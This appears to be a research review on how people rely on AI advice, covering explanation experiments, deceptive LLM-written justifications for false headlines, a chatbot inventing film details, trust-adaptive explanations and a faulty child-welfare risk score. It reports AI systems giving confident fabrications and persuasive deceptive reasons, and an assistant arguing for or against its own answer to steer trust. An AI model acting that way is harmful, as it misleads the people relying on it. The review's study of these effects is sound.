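In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may be why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. People in every group still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But even an equal increase for right and wrong predictions would have raised accuracy much less than it raised reliance, as in the earlier example of the reassuring feature.

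Explanations in this experiment gave participants little to check. A participant could read that a student would probably pass because she studied five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class, but both facts were already in a table the participant could see. Participants could confirm that the explanation described the student correctly and still not know whether she had passed.

### Picture puzzles and law-school questions

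Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, obtained opposite results on picture puzzles and verbal problems. Each picture puzzle was a grid of nine panels with one missing, and participants had to work out the pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options. The verbal problems were LSAT logic questions. The participants, all students in science and technology, received 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer.

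A preliminary experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each picture puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected a different model's prediction. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

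Explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. However, the students had already answered twice before reading the explanation, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The sample of 27 was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

In the two main experiments, 100 students did ten picture puzzles each, and 80 others did ten LSAT questions each. Each group of 20 students saw only one kind of help. Cohen and colleagues chose difficult problems on which the AI was right six times out of ten. They measured how often students accepted the AI's right answers and how often they recovered from its errors by rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one.

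| Problem and help given | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles, AI's answer and explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles, AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
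| LSAT, AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On picture puzzles, students who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, and neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved on that. Students who read explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors, and students who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80. However, each group had only 20 students with four wrong answers each, and the difference in recovery across all the groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055).

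The probabilities the AI gave for each of the eight options could also have helped by showing students when it was unsure and which option it ranked second. Someone who sees 45% beside one option and 40% beside another has reason to doubt the AI's first choice and also has a good alternative, which an explanation of the first choice would not provide.

On LSAT questions, explanations written by a language model did best on every measure. Students who read them accepted more of the AI's right answers and recovered from more of its errors, as calibration requires. They scored 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. This was probably complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but no group answered the questions without help.

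The first version of the paper called its results a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The revised version drops the phrase and concludes that no single kind of help was consistently best. This more cautious conclusion is justified, because the first version reported a highly significant difference in error recovery on picture puzzles but gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. These are different measures, so one figure was probably a copying mistake. The LSAT results contain the same duplication, so the significance of the recovery result there is uncertain too.

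In both main experiments, students gave the highest average trust rating to the most effective kind of help, although the first version also described ratings of trust and clarity as poor guides to performance. On picture puzzles, probabilities were most effective and were rated 4.54 out of 5 for trust, compared with 3.95 for explanations. On LSAT questions, language-model explanations were most effective and were rated 4.45, compared with 4.00 for probabilities. The differences in trust on picture puzzles were not significant, but they do not support the idea that students preferred the less useful format.

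Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than picture puzzles, because readers have to translate sentences about shapes back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different models, whose probabilities were not equally informative. On picture puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, while on LSAT questions it frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The probabilities may therefore have seemed less useful on LSAT questions because they were less informative, not because the problems were verbal.

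### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether there is a way through a maze. If it only replies "yes", she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check whether the route crosses a wall.

Verification makes even a poor AI useful. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *h* when she works alone, and she can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, she accepts its right answers and solves the other cases herself. Her accuracy is then

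*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI is right only 10% of the time, yet it raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

Checking the AI's answers also has to save time. Suppose a problem takes time *s* to solve, the AI's answer takes time *c* to check, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Someone who checks every answer and solves only the problems the AI got wrong spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*s* per problem on average, which is less than *s* only if *c* is less than *ps*. For example, if a maze takes three minutes to solve and 20 seconds to check, and the AI is right 80% of the time, this person spends an average of 56 seconds per maze. If checking takes two and a half minutes, the average rises to 186 seconds, and it would be faster to ignore the AI.

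Most explanations in the experiments don't allow this kind of checking. An AI that judges a film review to be positive might highlight the praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation seems sound, and only someone who reads to the end will find the mistake. An AI can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

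An explanation can sometimes show that an AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them is little evidence that it is the nearest, and the person would need to see the shortest route to each. Some answers can't be verified at the time by anyone, such as a prediction about whether a defendant will commit another crime.

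Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They did in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together performed better than either alone. The same was true of three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, people did equally well with just the AI's answer and confidence.

This pattern is open to doubt because Fok and Weld classified the tasks when they already knew the results, and "verifiable" can be interpreted loosely. One of the five successes is a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, but Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies without complementary performance. LSAT questions also fit the account poorly. Fok and Weld put Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations among those that do not allow verification, but Cohen and colleagues' students seem to have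 used LSAT explanations to catch errors. The explanations may have differed. Bansal and colleagues deliberately wrote a plausible argument for each wrong answer, while a language model's explanation for its own wrong answer may contain a visible gap in the reasoning. Until researchers measure verifiability before they know the results, this remains a guess.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea by varying how hard a problem was to solve and how hard the answer was to check. Across five studies, 731 participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a route, and when its suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

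In small and medium-sized mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often whether or not they could see the route. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, they followed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate when they could see the route. This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it saves a lot of work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in medium-sized mazes too, though, so the saving apparently has to be large.

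The other studies varied the effort of checking and the reward for it. Some participants received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which takes far longer to check than a line on the maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when checking was easier. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people often choose to over-rely because checking isn't worth the effort. Accepting the AI's suggestion takes no effort, and the suggestion is right four times out of five.

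These maze experiments show that people will use an explanation that makes a mistake easy to spot. The researchers built the simulated AI so that every wrong route had a visible fault, so the experiments didn't test whether explanations from real AI systems expose mistakes.

### A mistake on the same page

Participants in a hiring experiment could also have detected the faulty scores they were shown, but explanations made them more likely to accept those scores. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 German-speaking participants to rate how well six applicants suited an office job, from 0% to 100%. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters. With each CV, they saw a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. For three applicants, the score matched the average judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology.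 For the other three, it was 40% too low.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English as weaknesses, although his CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues intended such contradictions to help people notice that the score was wrong.

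Participants could partly tell the accurate scores from the inaccurate ones. Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by about 15 points on average and from the inaccurate ones by about 27. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were inaccurate, participants who saw charts stayed closer to them than those who did not. This finding was exploratory, and the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.17.

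The charts also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better. Average agreement with statements such as "I understand how the algorithm works" was 3.04 out of 5 with charts and 2.58 without. Ratings of trust and of the algorithm's competence hardly differed, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the charts' effect on what people did. In the experiments by Liang and Newell described earlier, by contrast, explanations raised trust but rarely changed what people chose.

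The effort of checking the charts may explain why they didn't help. To compare five bars with a CV, a participant had to find and judge the same five qualifications she would have needed to rate the applicant herself. But this doesn't explain why the charts did harm. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may make a system seem trustworthy, or that a feeling of understanding may be enough to make people scrutinise a score less.

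### Sources instead of reasons

When an AI answers a question from documents, a designer can help people check the answer by showing them the whole document, the relevant passages, or a language model's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the three. Passages and explanations both made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people who saw explanations were worse at detecting the AI's errors. They also trusted the answering AI more, although they trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the passages or the document.

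When the AI's answer was a list or a summary drawn from several parts of a document, accuracy was somewhat lower with selected passages or explanations than with the full text. Readers can use a passage to confirm that an item belongs on a list, but not to check that the list is complete.

People can also use source documents to check the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. The documents were easy to open, and participants often used them to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Participants who reported relying less on the AI used the documents more and its explanations less. But people who already doubted the AI had more reason to open the documents, so this doesn't show that reading them made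 anyone more careful.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which links to sources helped reduce over-reliance, although few participants inspected the linked sources. Links might still help people who never open them, if a missing link warns them that an answer has no support. But people who treat a link as proof are again judging the answer by its appearance.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Models can raise this score by rewriting their justifications, but only if they add outside information suited to the subject. This finding supports Fok and Weld's view that people need something to check an answer against. Researchers can use the score to test whether justifications provide this before running an experiment on decisions.

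### Explanations for false claims

Someone who wants to mislead people can ask a language model to justify a falsehood. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Some saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

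Wrong AI verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.7. Adding explanations to the wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by another 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.7.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it seems that lies are more persuasive, because people who start out closer to the truth have more room to move away from it than toward it. If someone correctly rates a true headline 4, for example, an honest explanation can raise her rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three.

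People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were no less likely to be misled by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated how well they could judge it.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers about 600 people who rated trivia. One of its examples shows how hard it can be to check a fluent explanation. The researchers had marked the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, but flight recorders are orange. The explanation labeled honest describes the box as matte black, and the one labeled deceptive describes it as bright orange to make it visible after a crash. Each researcher had checked the explanations independently,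 after instruction from a professional fact-checker. The published results for headlines don't include this item.

The effect is probably smaller with an ordinary AI system than in this experiment. The researchers picked the best of several explanations for each headline. Participants also could not find out that the fact-checker was wrong half the time, because nobody told them which headlines were true. Few people would keep using a fact-checker with that error rate.

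Deceptive explanations were less effective for false headlines when the conclusion did not follow from the reason given, even if the reason was true. For true headlines, whether the conclusion followed made no significant difference. A reader can notice a gap in an argument just by thinking about it, but she usually has to look up a stated fact to discover that it is false.

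## Wrong answers from chatbots and attempts to make users doubt them

Most experiments on AI advice make people pick an answer. Outside the laboratory, someone who is unsure can say "I don't know" and look for better evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do so when a chatbot offers them an answer.

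### Fewer people admit that they don't know

The five experiments involved 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would make up an answer, which it nearly always did. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it.

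| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without and with AI | Right answers, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Press coverage combined some of these results across studies. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, where the fall was largest. The accuracy figures are averages for the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from the unpaid groups in Study 2, the only study with a question about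 confidence.

The paid groups earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know", so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In Study 3, payment reduced how often people asked for the AI's advice from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six. Across the three studies, payment raised the accuracy of people with the AI by five to eight percentage points, but they still did much worse than people without the AI. Under the payment rule, the average person with the AI in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents, and the average person without it about 3 cents.

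The marking probably exaggerates the fall in accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and the researchers accepted "a car", so a vague guess earned credit while copying the AI's specific but wrong answer, a Fiat, did not. They also accepted "a green turtle" and "a white uniform", which each appeared in one of the 18 recorded AI responses used from Study 1b onwards, so someone who copied the AI every time would have got up to 11% right. The unpaid groups with the AI averaged 9%, about what we would expect if they copied nearly everything.

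### When the chatbot is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested good advice as well as bad. They study cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny rather than using it to aid one's own reasoning. Across three main experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

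People with access to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could choose whether to consult it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

| Group | Right answers alone | With the chatbot right | With the chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
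| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 1, people opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because many people give the same wrong answers without help. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

The chatbot's right answers helped people more than its wrong answers hurt them. People with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, versus 46% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people kept using it in the same way, they would do better with it than alone as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

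In Study 3, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the payments and feedback together cut the share of its wrong answers they followed from 80% to 58% and raised the share of its right answers they followed from 88% to 92%. The gap between the two rates grew from 8 to 35 percentage points, so participants were much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

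They seem to have managed this mainly by working harder on the puzzles. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot by 22 points, although that figure comes from only one puzzle per person. With pay and feedback, people got 63% right when they had the chatbot available and 64% when they didn't. A chatbot that is wrong half the time is little help to people who are already trying hard. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback.

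Time pressure may make people worse at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In Study 2, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 67% of the chatbot's right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, compared with 80% and 75% for people with no time limit, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Whether following wrong advice is over-reliance

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know. Nobody had told the participants that the tool was unreliable or which model it was, so they could judge it only by their experience of other chatbots. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right, though all three failed on the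 car. A person used to such models who follows a wrong answer about a film is in much the same position as the driver whose reliable navigation app sends her into a newly closed street.

From Study 1b onwards, the design also kept participants from seeing when a chatbot's answers were inconsistent. When asked three times which animal decorates the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix films, Step 3.5 Flash answered a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Anyone who saw all three answers would have realised that it was guessing, but each participant saw only one.

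Shaw and Nave's figures show how much a judgement of over-reliance depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If people kept using the chatbot exactly as they did in Study 1, but it were right on only 10% of the puzzles, they would score about 35%. That is worse than they do alone, so they would be over-relying on it. If it were right on 90%, the same behaviour would be under-reliance, because they would score about 67% when they could have scored 90% by following it every time.

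An experiment in which the advice is nearly always wrong shows how much harm a chatbot can do when it fails without warning, but not how much people should trust chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. People also often rely on AI too little. Workers on ChatBench gave AI advice too little weight, and the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people used advice less than they could have.

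"Surrender" is also a strong word for what Shaw and Nave measured. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. The researchers counted every such case as surrender, even if the person had thought hard about the puzzle and found the chatbot's justification convincing. Shaw and Nave do accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, and *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw as saying that "the key issue is calibration".

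### What the rise in confidence adds

In Study 2 of the film experiments, unpaid people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with the AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average but got 10% right.

This confidence makes the errors more serious. A driver who follows an app because she has nothing better can still watch for signs that it is wrong, but someone who is 76% sure has little reason to check. The confidence also explains why people answered when a mistake would cost them money. Paid participants with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, well above the 50% at which answering pays, so they were right to answer given what they believed.

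But high confidence doesn't prove that the belief was unreasonable. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about three times in four would give a similar rating. Shaw and Nave provide better evidence of a fault, because their chatbot was sometimes right. In Study 3, people got 74% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 38% when it was wrong, but their confidence was about the same in both cases. Even someone with good reason to trust the chatbot overall should be less confident, on average, when its answer is wrong and she can check the reasoning.

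People were overconfident even without the chatbot. In Study 1, people working alone were 65% confident and 46% accurate, while those with the chatbot were 77% confident and 51% accurate. The chatbot widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 points to 26.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three ways of making people more careful in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two difficult LSAT questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth read an argument for an answer the model never stated outright. The researchers arranged for about half the advice to be wrong. The table covers cases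 where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and unstated answers both significantly reduced over-reliance. They also seem to have increased under-reliance, though the increases could be due to chance. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in 90 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would, at these rates, stop people from accepting about two wrong answers but lead them to reject about 13 right ones.

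Only the disclaimer improved both rates, which is surprising because it looks the same beside every answer. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, or the result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues judged each measure by dividing how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice, and the disclaimer's result on the LSAT was the only significant improvement in twelve comparisons. This ratio is a poor guide because it can rise when people trust all advice less. In the earlier 70-case example, the 15-point fall in both rates that lowered the score would raise the ratio from 2 to 3.

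The same people also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, but no measure improved the ratio in this task. Some saw the AI's calculation without its last step, so they had to work out the suggested number themselves. The share who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved it towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Many may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

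On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice between the AI's answer and their own than when they made the right one. The disclaimer also helped a little with this. It was the only intervention under which people who followed the AI gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice.

Giving people more information can make them rely more on an AI without improving their judgement of its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's overall advice, either alone or with explanations, separate advice based on each type of data, or both. With both additions, people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 66.9% of cases, up from 61.8%. They followed the AI more often but were no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. The result still improved because about two thirds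 of the advice that participants rejected was right, so following more of it was enough.

### Adapting help to the user's trust

A measure that makes everyone more cautious is bad for people who are already too cautious. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore had an AI assistant give different help depending on how much the user currently trusted it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms, 30 cases each. For each case, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

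These ratings predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

If a user's trust was 4 or lower, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer. If trust was 9 or 10, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of explanation. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance, the opposing ones reduced over-reliance, and using both worked better than using either alone. Showing supporting explanations to everyone all the time was less useful and made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit may have come from taking longer to decide.

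Srinivasan and Thomason say that their method reduced inappropriate reliance by "up to 38%". They calculate inappropriate reliance by adding the percentage of right advice that people rejected to the percentage of wrong advice that they accepted, counting only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI. The 38% is the best of three results for supporting explanations at moments of low trust, and the worst was 9%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or proportions of the original figure, which can make a difference. When 60 people used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, inappropriate reliance at moments of high or low trust was 83.5% without adaptive help and 68.2% with it, a fall of 15 percentage points, or 18%.

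These comparisons are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups but couldn't randomize when their trust was low. If an explanation restores a user's trust, her later answers drop out of the low-trust results, so the groups may differ in which users remain in those results.

### Calibration or persuasion in two directions?

The assistant in these experiments has no information about whether its answer is right. It argues for the answer when the user's trust is low and against it when trust is high, which pushes trust towards the middle regardless of how trustworthy the AI is. Someone with good reason to rate an excellent AI at 9 will read reasons to doubt it, and someone who has caught a bad AI making mistakes will read arguments in its favour. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate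 than the user. They suggest that future systems could respond to whether trust matches the AI's trustworthiness.

Still, persuasion alone would not have produced their results. One version of the AI was overconfident and right on only 64% of the science questions, while people working alone were right on 67%. When the two disagreed, this AI would have been right slightly less than half the time, so persuading people to follow it more often would not have raised their scores. Yet supporting explanations did raise scores when trust was low. The explanations probably helped people judge the answer, perhaps because it is easier to argue well for a right answer than for a wrong one.

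The researchers also tried a message that contained no information. When trust was low, the screen displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared, although the AI did no extra thinking. This did not reduce inappropriate reliance. If it had, it would have done so by persuading users with a false claim.

The explanations can improve calibration on individual answers, but the rule for when to show them could weaken calibration over time. Suppose an update makes an assistant worse, and a user's trust falls from 8 to 4 as she notices its mistakes. Her distrust is warranted, but the assistant responds by giving her more reasons to accept its answers. A company could also drop the counter-explanations and keep only the supporting ones, which encourage use. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such methods to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that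 the system is modelling their trust.

A better rule would compare the user's trust with how often the AI and the user had each been right. This requires estimating the user's trust, and the best of the five methods the researchers tried gave estimates that correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings. It also requires knowing the right answers. Participants in this experiment saw them after every case, but people who ask a chatbot a question often never learn them.

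## Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no special training for the task and at most a few dollars at stake. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, trained staff deciding whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect were shown some wrong risk scores because of a computer fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined whether the staff followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones.

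### How screeners use the score

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether a social worker should investigate. The screener has the caller's account and can look up records on the family, such as criminal history and earlier child-welfare cases. These records contain hundreds of items, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a score from 1 to 20. The county intended it mainly for calls where the risk to the child was unclear.

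The tool originally had two models. One estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other the chance that someone would report the same child again. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, she also saw a "mandatory" flag, but she could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

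De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a screener can trust the score and still have good reason to act against it. The score summarises risk from a family's records, but the screener also has to consider what the caller described, whether anyone has investigated recently and how many investigations the county can carry out.

### Zeros in place of records

The scores were faulty because some of the database queries that supplied the models wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier cases might appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores displayed up to December 2017 with scores recalculated later from corrected data. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse, and reports on families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

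Two years later, the same researchers reanalysed a slightly smaller set of 10,946 reports in a paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). The displayed score was too low in 5,836 reports, too high in 2,652 and exactly right in 2,458, although most of the errors were small. The mandatory flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it, and appeared on 41 that should not have had it.

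Some of these differences arose instead because the recalculation used later information, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child. An investigation can reveal such information, so some families may have received a higher recalculated score because a screener had chosen to investigate them. The researchers think such changes had little effect on the scores.

### The same score, different decisions

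Screeners investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15 at different rates depending on whether the score was right. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often.

| Displayed score | Families investigated | Investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
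| Right or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners investigated about 30% of families even when the displayed score was in the lowest range. Among families that should have had the mandatory flag, the share they investigated was about the same whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. In most score ranges, they investigated families with these scores about as often as families whose scores were right. The clearest exception was at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all flagged families but 57% of those flagged by mistake. This is weak evidence that they could spot a mistaken flag, because only about 41 families were flagged by mistake and a nine-point difference in so small a group could easily be due to chance.

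The 2022 analysis found signs that mistaken flags did influence screeners. Their odds of investigating a wrongly flagged family were about 2.4 times as high as for a similar unflagged family, and these investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither estimate met the researchers' strict standard of statistical significance. The two analyses are compatible, because screeners may have discounted mistaken flags somewhat and still investigated more of these families than they would have otherwise. Some may also have doubted a flag but preferred not to ask a supervisor to overrule it.

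### Did screeners use the score at all?

Screeners could have produced the pattern in the table by ignoring the tool and relying on calls and records, so the researchers had to show that the tool changed decisions. The 2022 analysis found that, among families whose recalculated scores called for a flag, screeners investigated 65% before the county introduced the tool and 77% afterwards. For other families, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. Investigation rates had been similar in 2015 and early 2016, so a long-term trend probably does not explain these changes.

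The large rise in the rate for the high-risk families is surprising, because more than two thirds of them never received their flag. Most still had fairly high displayed scores, which may account for some of the rise. The researchers also suggest that the tool led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general, which could have helped them find high-risk families even when the displayed score was wrong.

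### Correcting errors without noticing them

The screeners could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. A screener who gives some weight to both the score and the records will investigate more often when the records are alarming, whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that the screeners had not detected it. But the researchers add that screeners might have trusted such a display and stopped checking the original records.

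The researchers think screeners coped well largely because they could still see the correct records and had time to read them. Screeners were also free to disagree with the tool, and many had learned to interpret the records before it existed. People trained with the score from the start might do worse. The researchers could not vary these factors, so they can't tell how much each one mattered.

Screeners could also compensate for this fault easily. Replacing a number with zero changes a score only if the number was not already zero, so the affected families had something in their records for a screener to find. If the records themselves had been wrong, they could have misled both the tool and the screener.

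That makes the fault a less reliable natural experiment, because it did not occur at random. Among families with the same recalculated score, Fogliato and colleagues found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A low score is very unlikely to have encouraged screeners to investigate, so these families were probably at higher risk in ways the recalculated score did not capture.

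### Whether the overrides were right

The recalculated score is the one the tool should have displayed, but it may still be a poor guide to a particular child's risk. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, cite a 2019 county report that put the tool's AUC at 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. A screener who overrode a faulty score may therefore have come closer to a correctly calculated score that was itself misleading.

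De-Arteaga and colleagues knew whether a family was accepted for services only if the county had investigated, so they could not count the children whom screeners wrongly left without an investigation. Even among investigated families, acceptance reflects a social worker's judgement and doesn't prove that the child was in danger. The outcomes suggest that screeners were generally right to investigate families whose scores were too low, but they don't show that any particular override was right for the child.

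### Later evidence from child protection

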